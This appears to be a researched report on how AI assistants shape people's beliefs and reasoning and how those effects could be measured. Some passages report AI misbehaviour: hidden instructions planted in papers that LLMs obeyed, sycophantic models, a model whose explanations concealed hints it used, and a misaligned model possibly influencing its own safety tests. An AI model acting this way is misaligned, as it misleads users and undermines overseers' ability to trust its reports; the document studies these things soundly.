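The organisers also hid instructions in the papers for any language model to include two randomly chosen phrases in its answer. About 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban contained both phrases, so some reviewers had apparently submitted AI text without reading it closely enough to notice them. This method would have missed anyone who rewrote the AI text or used AI without uploading the paper.

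To find out whether the rules affected decisions, the organisers randomly moved some papers from the looser rules to the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of these papers and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were almost identical. This is evidence against a large overall effect, but the trial compared rules, not AI use. In a sample of reviews by people randomly assigned to one set of rules, a detector classified 48% as human-written under the ban and 35% under the looser rules. When reviewers from both groups judged the same paper, the trial could rule out an average difference in scores of more than about 0.07 points on a six-point scale. If the rules changed only 13% of reviews, the effect on those reviews could still be as large as

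0.07 / 0.13 ≈ 0.5 points

If the rules changed more reviews than the detector suggests, the possible effect on each review would be smaller. But an average would miss errors that cancel out, for example if a model made reviewers too kind to some papers and too harsh on others.

Using AI may also improve reviews. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with strong reviews by well-paid experts and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. Human reviewers also often miss errors. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at another machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. But reviewers who relied on similar models would tend to miss the same flaws.

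### Politicians and officials

A few politicians are known to have asked assistants for advice. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in August 2025 that he often used them for a second opinion. Records released earlier that year showed that Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Neither case shows that an answer changed a policy.

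There is more evidence about drafting, but the evidence on speeches in the House of Commons is weak. The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches* reports that the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat accused Labour members of reading out ChatGPT's text. The Labour MP Mike Reader told PoliticsHome that many colleagues use tools like ChatGPT every day for letters and speeches. His team treats the opening "I rise to speak" as a sign of AI. Members of both Houses of Parliament used the phrase 601 times in roughly the first eight months of 2025, up from 227 in the same period of 2023. But MPs used it long before ChatGPT, and the hundreds of new members elected in 2024 may have picked it up from one another.

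Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) used a more careful method in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*. They trained a classifier to tell older parliamentary texts from AI-generated versions, then applied it to newer ones. In the UK, the share of texts with at least one paragraph flagged as AI-generated rose from 2.4% in 2021 to 15.5% in early 2026. The 2021 figure is effectively the false-alarm rate, since ChatGPT didn't yet exist. The share had already reached 3.5% in 2022, most of which came before ChatGPT's release, so changes in political language may explain a little of the rise. None of the texts disclosed AI use.

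Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026) describes these texts as motions, but the UK data consist of written statements. Ministers normally issue these, often from drafts by civil servants, so the results are better evidence about government departments than about speeches. They also can't show who decided what a statement should say.

### Does expertise protect people from wrong advice?

Expertise seems to protect people only partly. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong:

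| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others, but they still misread most of the scans that came with one. That group had only five radiologists, so the exact figure is uncertain.

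Larger and newer experiments also found that wrong advice misleads doctors. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate without AI and about 11 percentage points less accurate with a systematically biased AI model. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested a language model's advice on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Doctors who saw advice with deliberate errors in half of their cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who saw only correct advice. The errors misled doctors despite their training, but the experiment had no untrained group, so it couldn't measure whether the training helped.

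Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, conjectures that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable than others. His paper is about epistemic vigilance, the way people monitor what others tell them for reasons to doubt it. Fluent, helpful answers with no obvious motive may give people little cause for suspicion. Maynard suggests several reasons why this could affect sophisticated users more:

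- They use AI more, so they have more opportunities to be misled.
- They may be too confident that they would notice a problem, or may watch for factual mistakes while missing how an answer frames the question.
- They may weave AI so closely into their work that its suggestions feel like their own thoughts.
- They may be better at finding reasons to believe what AI has led them to believe.

Maynard calls this speculation and says nobody has tested it directly. Most existing evidence suggests the opposite. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people who did well on a reasoning test followed fewer wrong answers, and experience helped the radiologists. Maynard himself expects strong knowledge of a subject to protect people. His last reason draws on research by Dan Kahan and colleagues, which found that people who were better with numbers interpreted data with more political bias. But Michael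 Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no such link in a large US sample.

The argument about exposure could still be right. Suppose a casual user sees one wrong answer a week and accepts 80% of such answers, while an expert sees five and accepts 40%. The expert is half as likely to accept each one but still forms two false beliefs a week on average, compared with 0.8 for the casual user. Decision-makers also ask about subjects outside their expertise. An engineer who would spot an error in code may be no better than anyone else at judging an assistant's prediction of how voters will react to a new law.

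### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

Users can also influence AI companies' decisions directly. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with almost no notice. OpenAI had earlier withdrawn a flattering April update to GPT-4o, and GPT-5 was less sycophantic in the company's tests. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the old model, and others described its removal as losing a friend or partner.

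Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. He admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities. A week later, OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer and said that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though by then most people without a subscription couldn't choose it. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. It had used their feedback to shape the personality of newer models.

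The case shows that users' attachment can help change a company's decision within days, even when the replacement does better on the company's own tests. How much attachment contributed is unclear. People can reasonably complain about losing a familiar tool without being attached to it, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep paying customers happy. A technical fault had also made GPT-5 seem less capable on its first day.

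The case also doesn't show that OpenAI's managers had distorted beliefs, since they could see what users wanted and chose to provide it. The later retirement suggests that the pressure was temporary, or at least that a company can resist it once few people use a model. OpenAI also hadn't withdrawn GPT-4o as an emergency safety measure. A harder test would come if a company had to withdraw a popular model because it was dangerous and millions of its users didn't believe the warning.

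### How could distorted judgment lead to a safety failure?

A developer's risk assessment could go wrong if its staff trusted an AI model's mistaken analysis. Developers already rely on models for this work. Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to test it and to analyse the results. It acknowledged that a misaligned model (one with aims its developers didn't intend) could influence such tests. The disclosure shows that a model could distort an assessment, not that any assessment was wrong. The closest documented failure is the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released partly because test users liked it, though the model gave no advice about its own release.

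AI could also influence which problems researchers work on. *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that AI tools help individual scientists' careers but narrow the range of topics that science covers. The study covers AI tools in general, not only assistants, and the narrowing may occur because scientists move to subjects with plenty of data. Codreanu and colleagues report a tilt towards "safer questions", meaning less risky research projects rather than research on AI safety. These findings are some evidence that AI affects research priorities, but the idea that it draws researchers away from important safety problems has not been established, though it is plausible.

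Public support for regulation might fall if people trusted or liked their assistants too much to accept limits on them. Persuasion experiments show that a model can change people's opinions on policy when it is directed to, and the GPT-4o protests show that some users will campaign to keep a model. Neither shows that ordinary use weakens support for safety rules. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. Assistants could also make people more worried about AI than the evidence justifies.

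People who work on AI may also trust a model's account of itself. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was testing the company's LaMDA chatbot, became convinced that it was sentient, largely because of what it told him. Google reviewed his claims, rejected them and later fired him.

A model's explanation of its reasoning can mislead people too. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) put hints to the answers in test questions and looked for cases in which the hints changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of these cases. A safety team that took its explanations at face value would often have misunderstood why it gave an answer. There is good evidence that models' accounts of themselves can be wrong. At least one insider has believed such an account, but this kind of trust is not known to have caused a serious safety failure.

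## Which early effects are worth tracking, and how can they be measured?

Most of the evidence on how AI assistants affect beliefs and reasoning comes from one-time experiments. These can show that an assistant changed its users, but not whether the effect is growing across a population. To track that, researchers need to choose a measure whose rise or fall they can interpret, and repeat it year after year, as governments do with unemployment.

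### What makes an indicator useful?

A useful indicator changes early, while the harm is still small or easy to reverse. Attachment to an assistant may be one such indicator. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which people used an assistant for social and emotional purposes for five weeks. They grew more attached to it but did not report becoming more dependent on it. If attachment leads to dependence, measuring only dependence would have missed this early sign.

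An indicator also needs a clear link to a harm. Hours of use don't have one, because an accountant who works with an assistant all day may be in full control of what she does with it.

Analysts should separate the effects of assistants from changes in who uses them and why. Sharma and colleagues found disempowerment potential far more often in Claude conversations about relationships than in those about software. Suppose relationships make up 5% of conversations, and the rate is 8% in those conversations and 1% in all others. The overall rate is then 1.35%. If relationships grow to 10% of conversations, the overall rate rises to 1.7%, even though the assistant is no more harmful on any subject. Analysts can correct for this by holding the mix of subjects constant, but they can't correct for differences the logs don't show, such as newer users being lonelier.

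Finally, an indicator should distinguish worse beliefs from merely different ones. Someone who reads good arguments for a new railway and stops opposing it has changed her mind, but her beliefs haven't become worse. Researchers avoid this problem when they plant an error, because they know the right answer.

### Eight indicators

No single measure meets all four requirements and covers every kind of effect. These eight cover most of the effects that researchers have found so far:

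| Indicator | What to measure | Method | Present baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with false claims | How often an assistant gives in to a user who presses for an unjustified answer | Simulated conversations with each new model | 26–64% of deliberately difficult scenarios, across eight models (Pulipaka and colleagues) |
| Confidence against accuracy | Average confidence minus the share of answers that are right | Experiments on questions with known answers | About 26 points with an assistant that was wrong half the time, 19 without it (from Shaw and Nave's results) |
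| Acceptance of planted errors | Share of wrong answers or suggestions that people accept | Errors that researchers insert | 80% in puzzles (Shaw and Nave), 65% in students' research proposals (Tao and colleagues) |
| Unaided performance after withdrawal | Score without the assistant, compared with people who never had it | Randomised access, then removal | 71% of fraction problems solved, compared with 77% (Liu and colleagues) |
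| Variety of ideas | Similarity between different people's answers to the same task | Comparison of groups with and without AI | 0.87 points more similar on a 100-point scale (Doshi and Hauser) |
| Reality distortion potential | Share of conversations that could severely distort a user's beliefs | Analysis of chat logs | 0.076% of Claude conversations (Sharma and colleagues) |
| Dependence | Share of users who are unhealthily attached or can't manage without the assistant | Chat logs, surveys and withdrawal | 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened attachment (OpenAI) |
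| Willingness to say "I don't know" | Share of hard questions that people decline to answer | Experiments with optional advice | 17–44% without AI, 1–6% with it (Marcoccia and colleagues) |

These baselines are for comparison with later repetitions of the same tests. They don't show how common each effect is in the population, because most were each measured in only one experiment and several were measured with tasks designed to cause mistakes.

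Planted errors and unaided performance come closest to meeting all four requirements, because researchers know which answers are wrong and can randomly assign who gets the assistant. The assistant's agreement with false claims is the quickest to measure, since developers can test it before releasing a model, but this measures the assistant, not its users. Variety is the hardest to interpret, because less variety is an improvement if all the answers are correct.

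Some indicators can only be interpreted together. People might say "I don't know" more often because they have become more careful, or because an assistant has made them doubt things they knew. If their accuracy on the questions they answer also rises, greater care is the more likely explanation. Scores with and without the assistant also need to be interpreted together, since one can rise while the other falls.

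Employers could measure how often staff accept AI errors in ordinary work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review by international experts, mentions a proposal for "reliance drills", in which organisations periodically test whether staff rely too heavily on AI. For example, a ministry could insert a known mistake into an AI-written briefing, see who catches it, and correct it before anyone acts on it. The report also describes an experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when doing so took extra effort. A drill that used only mistakes that were easy to correct would therefore make staff look more careful than they are.

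### Analysing conversations without reading them

Chat logs show what people do with assistants outside experiments, but they also contain some of the most private things people write. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, an Anthropic tool that lets researchers study patterns without opening individual conversations. It works in stages:

1. A language model rates each conversation, for example for how far it could distort the user's beliefs.
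2. The model writes a short description of the relevant behaviour.
3. Software turns the descriptions into lists of numbers and groups similar ones together.
4. A model summarises each group, with illustrative phrases in place of users' exact words.

Researchers then read the summaries. One group of people had the assistant write all their romantic messages, often over 50 to 100 exchanges. The assistant supplied the wording, emojis and timing, with instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". Just counting conversations would not have revealed this pattern.

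The privacy protection limited Sharma and colleagues to analysing single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether someone returned a month later with a firmer false belief. They expect small distortions to compound when repeated, but if one person had fifty slightly misleading conversations, the data would show fifty mild cases with nothing to link them.

A change in the measuring tool can also be mistaken for a change in the effect being measured. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones, because its definitions and methods will change. A company can reduce this problem by keeping a fixed sample of old conversations and rerating them whenever it changes the classifier. If the rate in that sample rises, the new classifier caused the increase.

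Disagreement among human raters also limits how accurate these measurements can be. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies to distressed users were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so a classifier that matched one clinician perfectly would still disagree with another in about a quarter of cases.

### Taking the assistant away

To measure what people can do alone, researchers could recruit regular users of AI assistants, ask a random half to stop using them for a month, and then give everyone the same test of how well they judge new claims without help. If the people who stopped did better, continued use was probably making the others worse at this, and the effect was at least partly reversible.

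If the two groups did equally well, regular use might have done no harm, or it might have done harm that persisted after a month without the assistant. To tell these apart, researchers need people's scores from before they began using assistants, or a comparison with people who never used them. Both are becoming harder to find as use spreads, which is a reason to collect baseline scores now, particularly from children.

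Researchers can also vary how people use an assistant instead of removing it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial with 2,028 UK adults, who talked with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, and randomly assigned each person a strength. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. A separate trial gave 1,506 people only one conversation in the month.

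This design varies the strength of one feature of the assistant, as a drug trial varies the dose. If harm rises steadily as the feature gets stronger, the feature is probably responsible, and a developer can see how much of it people tolerate. Comparing the effects of one conversation with those of a month of conversations helps show whether they build up.

Service failures sometimes remove an assistant from everyone at once. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers a Reddit community for users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk with AI characters. During one failure, posts rose to more than 30 times the usual hourly number. Many posts during such failures described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. The surge alone proves little, because people complain whenever a popular service breaks. The descriptions of distress are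 more informative, but users who stayed calm had less reason to post.

### Following the same people for years

A panel study measures the same people repeatedly, so researchers can see whether a person changed before or after their use of AI did. Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 adults a year after the five-week experiment of 2024. People who were more motivated to use AI in 2024, whether for escape, company, entertainment or practical help, had more problems controlling their use in 2025. What they used AI for explained more of this link than how often they used it. The problems were greater among people who turned to AI to manage their feelings or get through difficulties.

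This suggests that a shift towards emotional use could be an early sign of problematic use that a company could detect in its logs. But Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only in 2025, so some participants may already have had problems when they reported their motives. The questionnaire for problematic use also includes items about turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, so it partly measures emotional use itself, which would strengthen the measured link between the two.

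Panel studies can reveal losses that short studies miss. Suh and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which immediate improvements from using AI hid a gradual decline in expertise and independent judgment.

The main practical difficulty is keeping people in the study. About a quarter of the original experiment's 149 participants were missing a year later. If those who left were the heaviest users, or the ones who had given up AI, results from the remaining group would be misleading.

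### Do dependence scales measure the right thing?

Psychologists usually measure dependence with questionnaires adapted from research on addiction. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (Yu, Chen and Yang, 2024) has 11 items about signs such as constantly thinking about ChatGPT, struggling to cut down, losing sleep and hiding use from others. People with higher scores tend to report more depression and distress, so the scale seems to measure more than heavy use.

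Existing dependence scales may miss the kind of dependence that matters most for reasoning. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who said they felt dependent on AI did not, as a group, score as dependent on existing scales. Participants described dependence as a combination of constant use, a wish to save effort, and handing tasks to AI. They also described losing abilities and feeling inadequate.

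People who called themselves dependent rarely used chatbots to manage their feelings. Their typical answer was 2 out of 5, compared with 1 for everyone else. But they typically gave the highest possible rating to using chatbots to make life easier. Emotional dependence and dependence on AI for thinking therefore seem to be different problems, and a company that tracks only emotional dependence could overlook a student who can't begin an essay without help.

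Self-description isn't a reliable measure either. Some of the 74 may simply use AI a lot and feel guilty about it, and critics of addiction scales warn against treating intensive use as an illness without evidence that it disrupts someone's life. To help settle the matter, researchers could remove the assistant for a week and record which tasks people do worse, which they abandon, and which they do just as well. These changes in people's work would be a better measure of dependence than how they feel during the week.

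### A test that needs no answer key

Many important questions have no agreed answer, or won't have one for years. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that doesn't require an agreed answer. It relies on the martingale property, a rule of probability under which a rational person's expected future belief equals her present belief. If she expects to be more confident of something tomorrow, she should already be more confident of it today.

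Suppose she is 70% sure of a claim and is about to see evidence that points to the truth 60% of the time. The chance that it will support the claim is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%

She starts with a belief of 70%. Supporting evidence would raise it to 78%, and opposing evidence, which has a 46% chance, would lower it to 61%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is also 70%. She knows her belief will change, but she can't predict in which direction.

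He and colleagues turn this into a score, M, by fitting a straight line to many changes of belief:

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + random error

If M is positive, beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. He and colleagues applied the test to the written reasoning of language models on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about academic papers. A second model judged how strongly each piece of reasoning supported a claim at its start and at its end. Positive scores were widespread. On questions with known outcomes, higher scores were associated with less accurate predictions, so the test seems to detect a real fault in reasoning.

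Researchers could apply the same calculation to people who talk with an assistant. Suppose 100 people start 70% sure of a claim and end 76% sure on average, while another 100 start at 30% and end at 24%. The two groups began 40 points apart and their changes differ by 12 points, so M is 12/40, or 0.3. Their beliefs became more entrenched, and researchers can say so without deciding whether the claim is true.

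Scores below zero are harder to interpret. If people who are 90% sure are right only 60% of the time, good evidence will tend to make them less sure, which is an improvement. Careless answers also lower the score, because someone who meant 70 but entered 80 will probably give a lower number next time. Researchers would therefore need a control group that answers twice without talking to an assistant.

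An assistant can also pass the test while misleading people. In Batista and Griffiths' model of sycophancy, M is zero because the average belief doesn't move, although many users become more confident in something false. The test can reveal entrenchment, but a good score doesn't show that anyone has learned anything, so researchers still need some questions with known answers.

### How large must a study be?

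Rare effects need enormous samples. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, they then need roughly

conversations per group = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The number 7.85 comes from choosing 5% and 80%. Severe reality distortion potential occurs in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations with Claude. To detect a rise from that rate to 1 in 1,000, researchers would need about 260,000 conversations per group, with about 200 severe cases in one group and 260 in the other. They would need more if some users contributed many conversations, because one person's conversations tend to resemble one another.

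For a difference between two averages, the formula is simpler:

people per group = 2 × 7.85 / d²

Here d is the effect size. Detecting a d of 0.2, which would be 3 points on a test where scores typically vary by 15, takes about 400 people per group. Detecting a d of 0.034, which Velez and colleagues found after eight weeks of covert persuasion, would take about 13,600 per group.

A university can recruit 800 people. If it lost participants as quickly as Suh and colleagues did, it would have to start with about 520 in each group to have 400 left after one year, or about 890 to have 400 left after three. Either study would be expensive but feasible.

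Only AI companies have enough current conversations to track the rare effects. Public collections such as WildChat hold a million or more, but they come from people who agreed to share their chats, and they appear too late to show what a new model is doing. Anthropic's sample from one week in December 2025 was large enough to divide into five groups of 260,000 conversations.

Collecting more data doesn't correct a biased classifier, and it makes researchers more confident in the wrong result. If a new version of the classifier wrongly flagged one more ordinary conversation in every 4,300, it would produce the same apparent rise from 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 1,000.

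### What developers track now

Since October 2025, OpenAI's standard safety checks have included tests for emotional reliance and for replies to mental health emergencies. In newer tests, a simulated user talks with the model at length and adapts to its replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers ChatGPT updates from that August, reports that 96.1% of replies from the larger new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, met the company's standard for emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. That difference could be due to chance, but the drop on self-harm, from 96.7% to 90.1%, was statistically significant.

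But when OpenAI tried the new model with real users, it found no increase in undesirable replies in either area, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. Both results could be right, since the simulated users were deliberately difficult, and a model may do worse in the hardest conversations while handling ordinary ones as well as before.

OpenAI also tracks factual mistakes, and reports that the same model made roughly 60% fewer than an earlier one on three sets of difficult prompts. One set came from conversations in which users had reported an error, so it can't include mistakes that users believed, which are the ones most relevant to epistemic effects. OpenAI reported that its September model, GPT-6 Astra, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among under-18s. All these tests grade the assistant's replies and don't measure whether users' beliefs become more accurate or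 whether users can still reason without help.

To study how people ask Claude for personal guidance, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, so that a few heavy users wouldn't dominate the results. It used a classifier to measure sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged and gave only deserved praise. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations, according to an extract quoted by Willison (2026). The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

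Anthropic used the findings in training, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in guidance about relationships. But the classifier rated Claude's manner without checking whether the user was mistaken. On spiritual questions, which often have no agreed answer, it may be hard to tell flattery from tact.

### What governments and outsiders can see

AISI measures effects on people directly. In a survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters, 32% of chatbot users said they had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. AISI then compared chatbots with ordinary internet searches in randomised trials. Chatbots increased belief in accurate information and reduced belief in misinformation by almost exactly the same amount as searches did. AISI notes that other studies have found otherwise.

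A separate AISI survey of 2,028 people found that 33% had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* describes a team that is developing ways to collect data on AI's effects on society and indicators of the risks. The team's four priorities include emotional dependence and "critical overreliance", which mainly means depending on AI to run things like energy grids and supply chains. They don't include a gradual decline in how carefully the public checks AI's answers, though the team is also interested in how AI affects the information people receive.

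The *International AI Safety Report 2026* collects other people's findings and does no monitoring of its own. Its section on risks to human autonomy covers critical thinking, excessive trust in automated advice, and emotional dependence. It identifies three obstacles to measuring these effects: researchers don't agree on a definition of autonomy, they have little access to real conversations, and few studies follow people for long. It adds that methods for detecting effects on whole societies are lacking.

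Its summary also reports that doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% after several months of using it. In the Polish colonoscopy study, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, which was about a fifth of the original rate. Anyone who tracks an indicator over time has to state whether a change is in percentage points or relative to the baseline.

Outsiders can test the public versions of models, run experiments with volunteers, and ask people about their habits. For example, the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports that users increasingly seek personal support from AI. But outsiders can't see how often something goes wrong across all conversations, or what a company learned from trying two versions on its users. Companies could help without sharing anyone's chats if they let independent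 researchers choose the questions, ran the analysis on company computers, and released only the totals.

### Could a measured effect trigger action?

Developers' current thresholds depend mostly on what a model can do. An effect-based threshold would require a developer to act once measured harm, or conversations likely to cause it, reached a set level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers' safety frameworks typically don't set explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike the rules for aviation or nuclear power. Even frameworks that cover persuasion, such as the chipmaker NVIDIA's, rate the model rather than its effect on users.

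Sudden changes in an assistant's behaviour would be the easiest to track. A developer could give a new version to a random 1% of users and halt the release if severe reality distortion potential was 30% more common than with the old version. At 100 million conversations a day, that 1% would supply the necessary 260,000 conversations in about six hours. Random assignment would rule out a change in the kind of people using the assistant as the explanation for any difference. A check like this might have caught the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 before it reached everyone.

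Slow changes in people need a different response. Suppose a yearly panel found that the share of planted errors regular users caught had fallen by 10 percentage points in two years. It would be hard to tell whether AI assistants caused the drop and, if so, which company's. The result could justify a randomised trial or a requirement to share data, but not the withdrawal of a product.

Frequent testing would also cause false alarms. A company that tested eight indicators every month at 5% significance would make 96 comparisons a year. Even if nothing had changed, about five would appear significant, and about half of those would suggest that things had got worse. Requiring the same result in a second sample would remove most false alarms but cause some delay.

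The developer would also have to decide in advance which evidence counts. Otherwise, when results conflict, it could pick the more convenient one. In OpenAI's August results, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor on self-harm with simulated users but not with real ones.

Policymakers may have to decide before the risks are clear, but waiting for better evidence could leave society exposed. The International AI Safety Report calls this an "evidence dilemma". Yang and colleagues favour acting early because epistemic decline could damage the ability to respond. The dilemma matters less for small, reversible measures, since pausing a release for a week requires much weaker evidence than banning a product.

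### Privacy, gaming and who decides

The most informative data are also the most intrusive. To learn whether someone's beliefs are becoming less accurate, a company would have to link their conversations over months and draw conclusions about their health, politics and relationships. Such a record could leak, and a government could demand it. It is safer to study long-term changes in volunteers who agree to share their histories, although they may not be typical. For everyone else, companies can count patterns within single conversations and accept that they will miss some gradual harm.

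If a score can block a release, a company has a reason to improve the score instead of the assistant. OpenAI describes a harmless version of this problem in its medical tests, where longer answers can score higher without being more useful. On one 100-point test, it therefore deducts about 3 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. With reality distortion, a developer might train its assistant to avoid emphatic words such as "CONFIRMED" while still selecting facts that suit the user. Scores from a classifier that looks for emphatic agreement would improve, but users would be just as misled.

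Outside auditors can make the tests harder to game by keeping some of them secret and changing them regularly. Testing people's ability to spot errors also helps, because a company can change its assistant's phrasing more easily than it can improve that ability in a large group of people. But an assistant could still coach people to spot the particular kind of error the test uses.

The hardest objection to tracking distorted beliefs is that someone has to decide what counts as one. In Anthropic's study, the company used its own model and instructions to make that judgment. A woman who tells an assistant that her manager wants to force her out may be right, and nobody can tell from the conversation alone. A government that controlled the definition could classify criticism of itself as a distortion and require assistants to correct it.

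Sharma and colleagues partly avoid this problem with values by asking whether a judgment fits the user's own values, not whether it is a good judgment. But raters usually have to guess what those values are. Sharma and colleagues also don't treat deference as harmful in itself, since people reasonably defer to doctors.

A threshold would be easier to defend if it used beliefs that can be checked, such as whether two medicines are safe together or what a law requires. For politics, religion and private life, researchers can measure how people reach their views instead of which views they hold. They can test whether people notice an error planted in an argument for their own side, whether they can state the best case against their position, and whether talking with an assistant predictably pushes them further in the direction they already leaned. People with opposing views could accept these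 tests if both sides help write the questions.
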